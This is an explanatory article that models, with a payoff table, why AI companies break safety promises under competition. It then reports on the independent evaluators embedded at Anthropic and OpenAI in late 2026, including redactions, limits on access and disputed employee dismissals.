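Companies can break safety promises even if they would all prefer to keep them. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model and can either release it now or wait six months to make it safer. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, on an invented scale. B faces the same choice with the same values.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
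| **A waits** | 4 | 0 |
| **A releases now** | 3 | 2 |

Companies A and B do best if both wait. If A waits alone, it loses its customers to B and the public still faces the risk from B's model. So A has to estimate the probability, p, that B will wait.

1. If A waits, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 4p.
2. If A releases now, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2.
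3. Waiting is better if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p has to be greater than 2/3.

If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will wait, A releases now, although it would much prefer that both waited. B may reason in the same way. Having more competitors makes A less likely to wait. If A has four competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all four wait is about 66%, which is slightly too low for A to wait.

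Anthropic's February revision makes sense in these terms, since a company with a large lead loses less by waiting. But if every company waits only when it is well ahead, at most one will wait.

Several measures can change the calculation:

- A public commitment makes it embarrassing to release early. If the damage to A's reputation is worth 1 point, A waits as long as p is above 1/3. The damage is smaller if A can quietly rewrite the commitment first.
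- Outside evaluators can tell A whether B is really waiting. If their report raises A's estimate from 60% to 90%, A waits too, without any penalty.
- A penalty makes early release less attractive, and audits make the penalty more likely. Suppose the penalty is worth 5 points. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected cost is 1 point, the same as the damage to A's reputation. If audits raise the chance to 50%, the expected cost is 2.5 points, and A does better by waiting whatever B does.

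Trust is not enough to make companies keep their promises if the first to release gains a very large advantage. If releasing alone is worth 5 points to A instead of 3, A releases even when it is certain that B will wait, so proof from evaluators that B is keeping its promise would not stop A from breaking its own. A would wait only if a penalty or something else made releasing less attractive. A company that expects AGI to win it the whole market is in this position, so voluntary promises may be least reliable for the most powerful systems.

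### Have the outside evaluators moved in?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee level" access. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Its main points include a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

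By late November Anthropic had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started a narrower programme.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

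Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Three weeks later METR published its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. This information is useful to a competitor who wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot follow most of its reasoning.

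Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

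#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that each assessor gets the models, code, data and monitoring systems its work requires. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

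The assessors can see less than an ordinary employee can. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

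OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme plausibly satisfied the White House accord. He did not think the programme met Altman's pledge, which OpenAI had left out of its announcement.

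Conversations with employees can reveal problems that an evaluator would not know to look for. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, OpenAI's assessors may learn less from the staff they are allowed to interview than the written agreements suggest.
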